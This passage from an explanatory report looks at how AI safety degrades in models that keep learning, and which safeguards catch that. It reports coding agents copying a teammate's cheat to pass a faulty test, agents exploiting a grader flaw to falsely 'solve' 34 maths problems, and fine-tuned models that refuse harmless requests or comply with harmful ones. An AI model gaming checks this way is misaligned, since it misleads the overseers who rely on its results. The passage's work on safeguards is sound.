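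|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| Three tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 4.9% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| Tasks and both remedies | 1.4% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 17.3% |

Staying close to the original outputs works well for Llama, which was already fairly safe, but it preserves Mistral's faults. Training on safe answers makes both models refuse many harmless requests. The models' scores on the three tasks were similar whichever remedy was used, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the loss of safety and the excessive refusals.

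Both models are small and old, and the tasks were not conversations with real users, so the figures don't predict how much a leading model would forget. Some of the loss may also be easy to reverse. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), part of the apparent forgetting in such experiments is recoverable, and freezing a network's bottom layers largely prevents it.

Safety can decline without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent summarize strategies from its past work over three rounds and placed those summaries in its prompt. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a separate test, the researchers gave models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such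 as a customer service agent offering refunds. In over 60% of cases, leading models of the time took actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the company. The researchers wrote those records, so the test doesn't measure how often memory misleads agents in practice.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured a related effect among agents whose weights never changed. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. They could instead report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. In the main experiments, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

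Rejecting cheats didn't always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but the record also showed them code that worked. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating to 20% when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but only to 82% when it did.

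The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

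Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary work. Google DeepMind observed a case in which its agents found the cheat themselves. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to "solve" the other 34. Even retraining the model every five hours would have been too slow to prevent this.

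### What each safeguard catches

Tests before each update catch problems that someone has thought to measure. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before release, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would add tests for sycophancy. Tests for a model that keeps learning should measure harmful compliance and needless refusals as well as task performance.

Each new version also has to be compared with the original release, not only with the version before it. If each update raised harmful compliance by 0.2 percentage points, a test with 240 requests would be unlikely to detect the change, because its margin of error is about 3 points at Llama's original rate. But with one update every five hours, harmful compliance would rise by 20 points in three weeks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its evaluation,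 and testing it again as soon as it exceeds that limit.

It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse are still intact, which might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. The evidence so far is discouraging for the simplest version of this idea. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in the models' internal activity associated with refusing. In Mistral, training on safe answers changed this direction far more than training on the original outputs did, yet led to much less harmful compliance (1.0% compared with 46.7%), so developers still need to test behaviour.

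Chan proposes testing for consistency when the right answers change over time, though a model that is consistently wrong would pass such a test. For example, traffic laws may change, but a self-driving car should obey them equally well by day and by night.

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. It can catch problems that appear only in real use, and it limits how many people they affect. Detecting rare failures requires a large first group. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone must recognize it. The GPT-4o update passed a trial of this kind. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the ratings look good.

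Rolling back to the old model limits the damage from problems that people notice after release, but it can't reverse what users did on the new model's advice. It works only if the developers have kept the old version and can restore the agents' notes as well as their weights. Vaid's results suggest that developers should delete cheats from a shared record rather than leave them there marked as rejected, because many agents copied cheats that were marked that way.

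Logged randomisation helps to find gradual changes and their causes. If an insurer keeps a random 1% of its customers on the original version of its program, a rise in complaints only among the other 99% is probably due to the updates, while a rise in both groups suggests another cause, such as a flood. If the program also records the probability of each choice it makes, the insurer can use the logs to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. The comparison between the two groups becomes unreliable if they influence each other, for example because both versions of the program read the same notes.

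All these safeguards except the tests before release depend on seeing some harm first, so they don't answer Hubinger's objection. Limits on exploration can prevent harm by restricting which users and actions the system may experiment with. The insurer could let its program try different wordings in letters but require a person to approve any refusal of a claim above €1,000. If the largest claims are worth €1 million, this could reduce $\rho$, and with it the bound on losses, by a factor of 1,000.

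Such limits also reduce what the system can learn. Excluding children and people in a crisis from experiments protects them from bad trials but gives developers less evidence about how the system treats them. A mentor could decide what to do in those cases and provide examples for the system to learn from. Developers also need to prevent the system from altering its own training process, logs and stored earlier versions, because they need these intact to detect and reverse a bad update.
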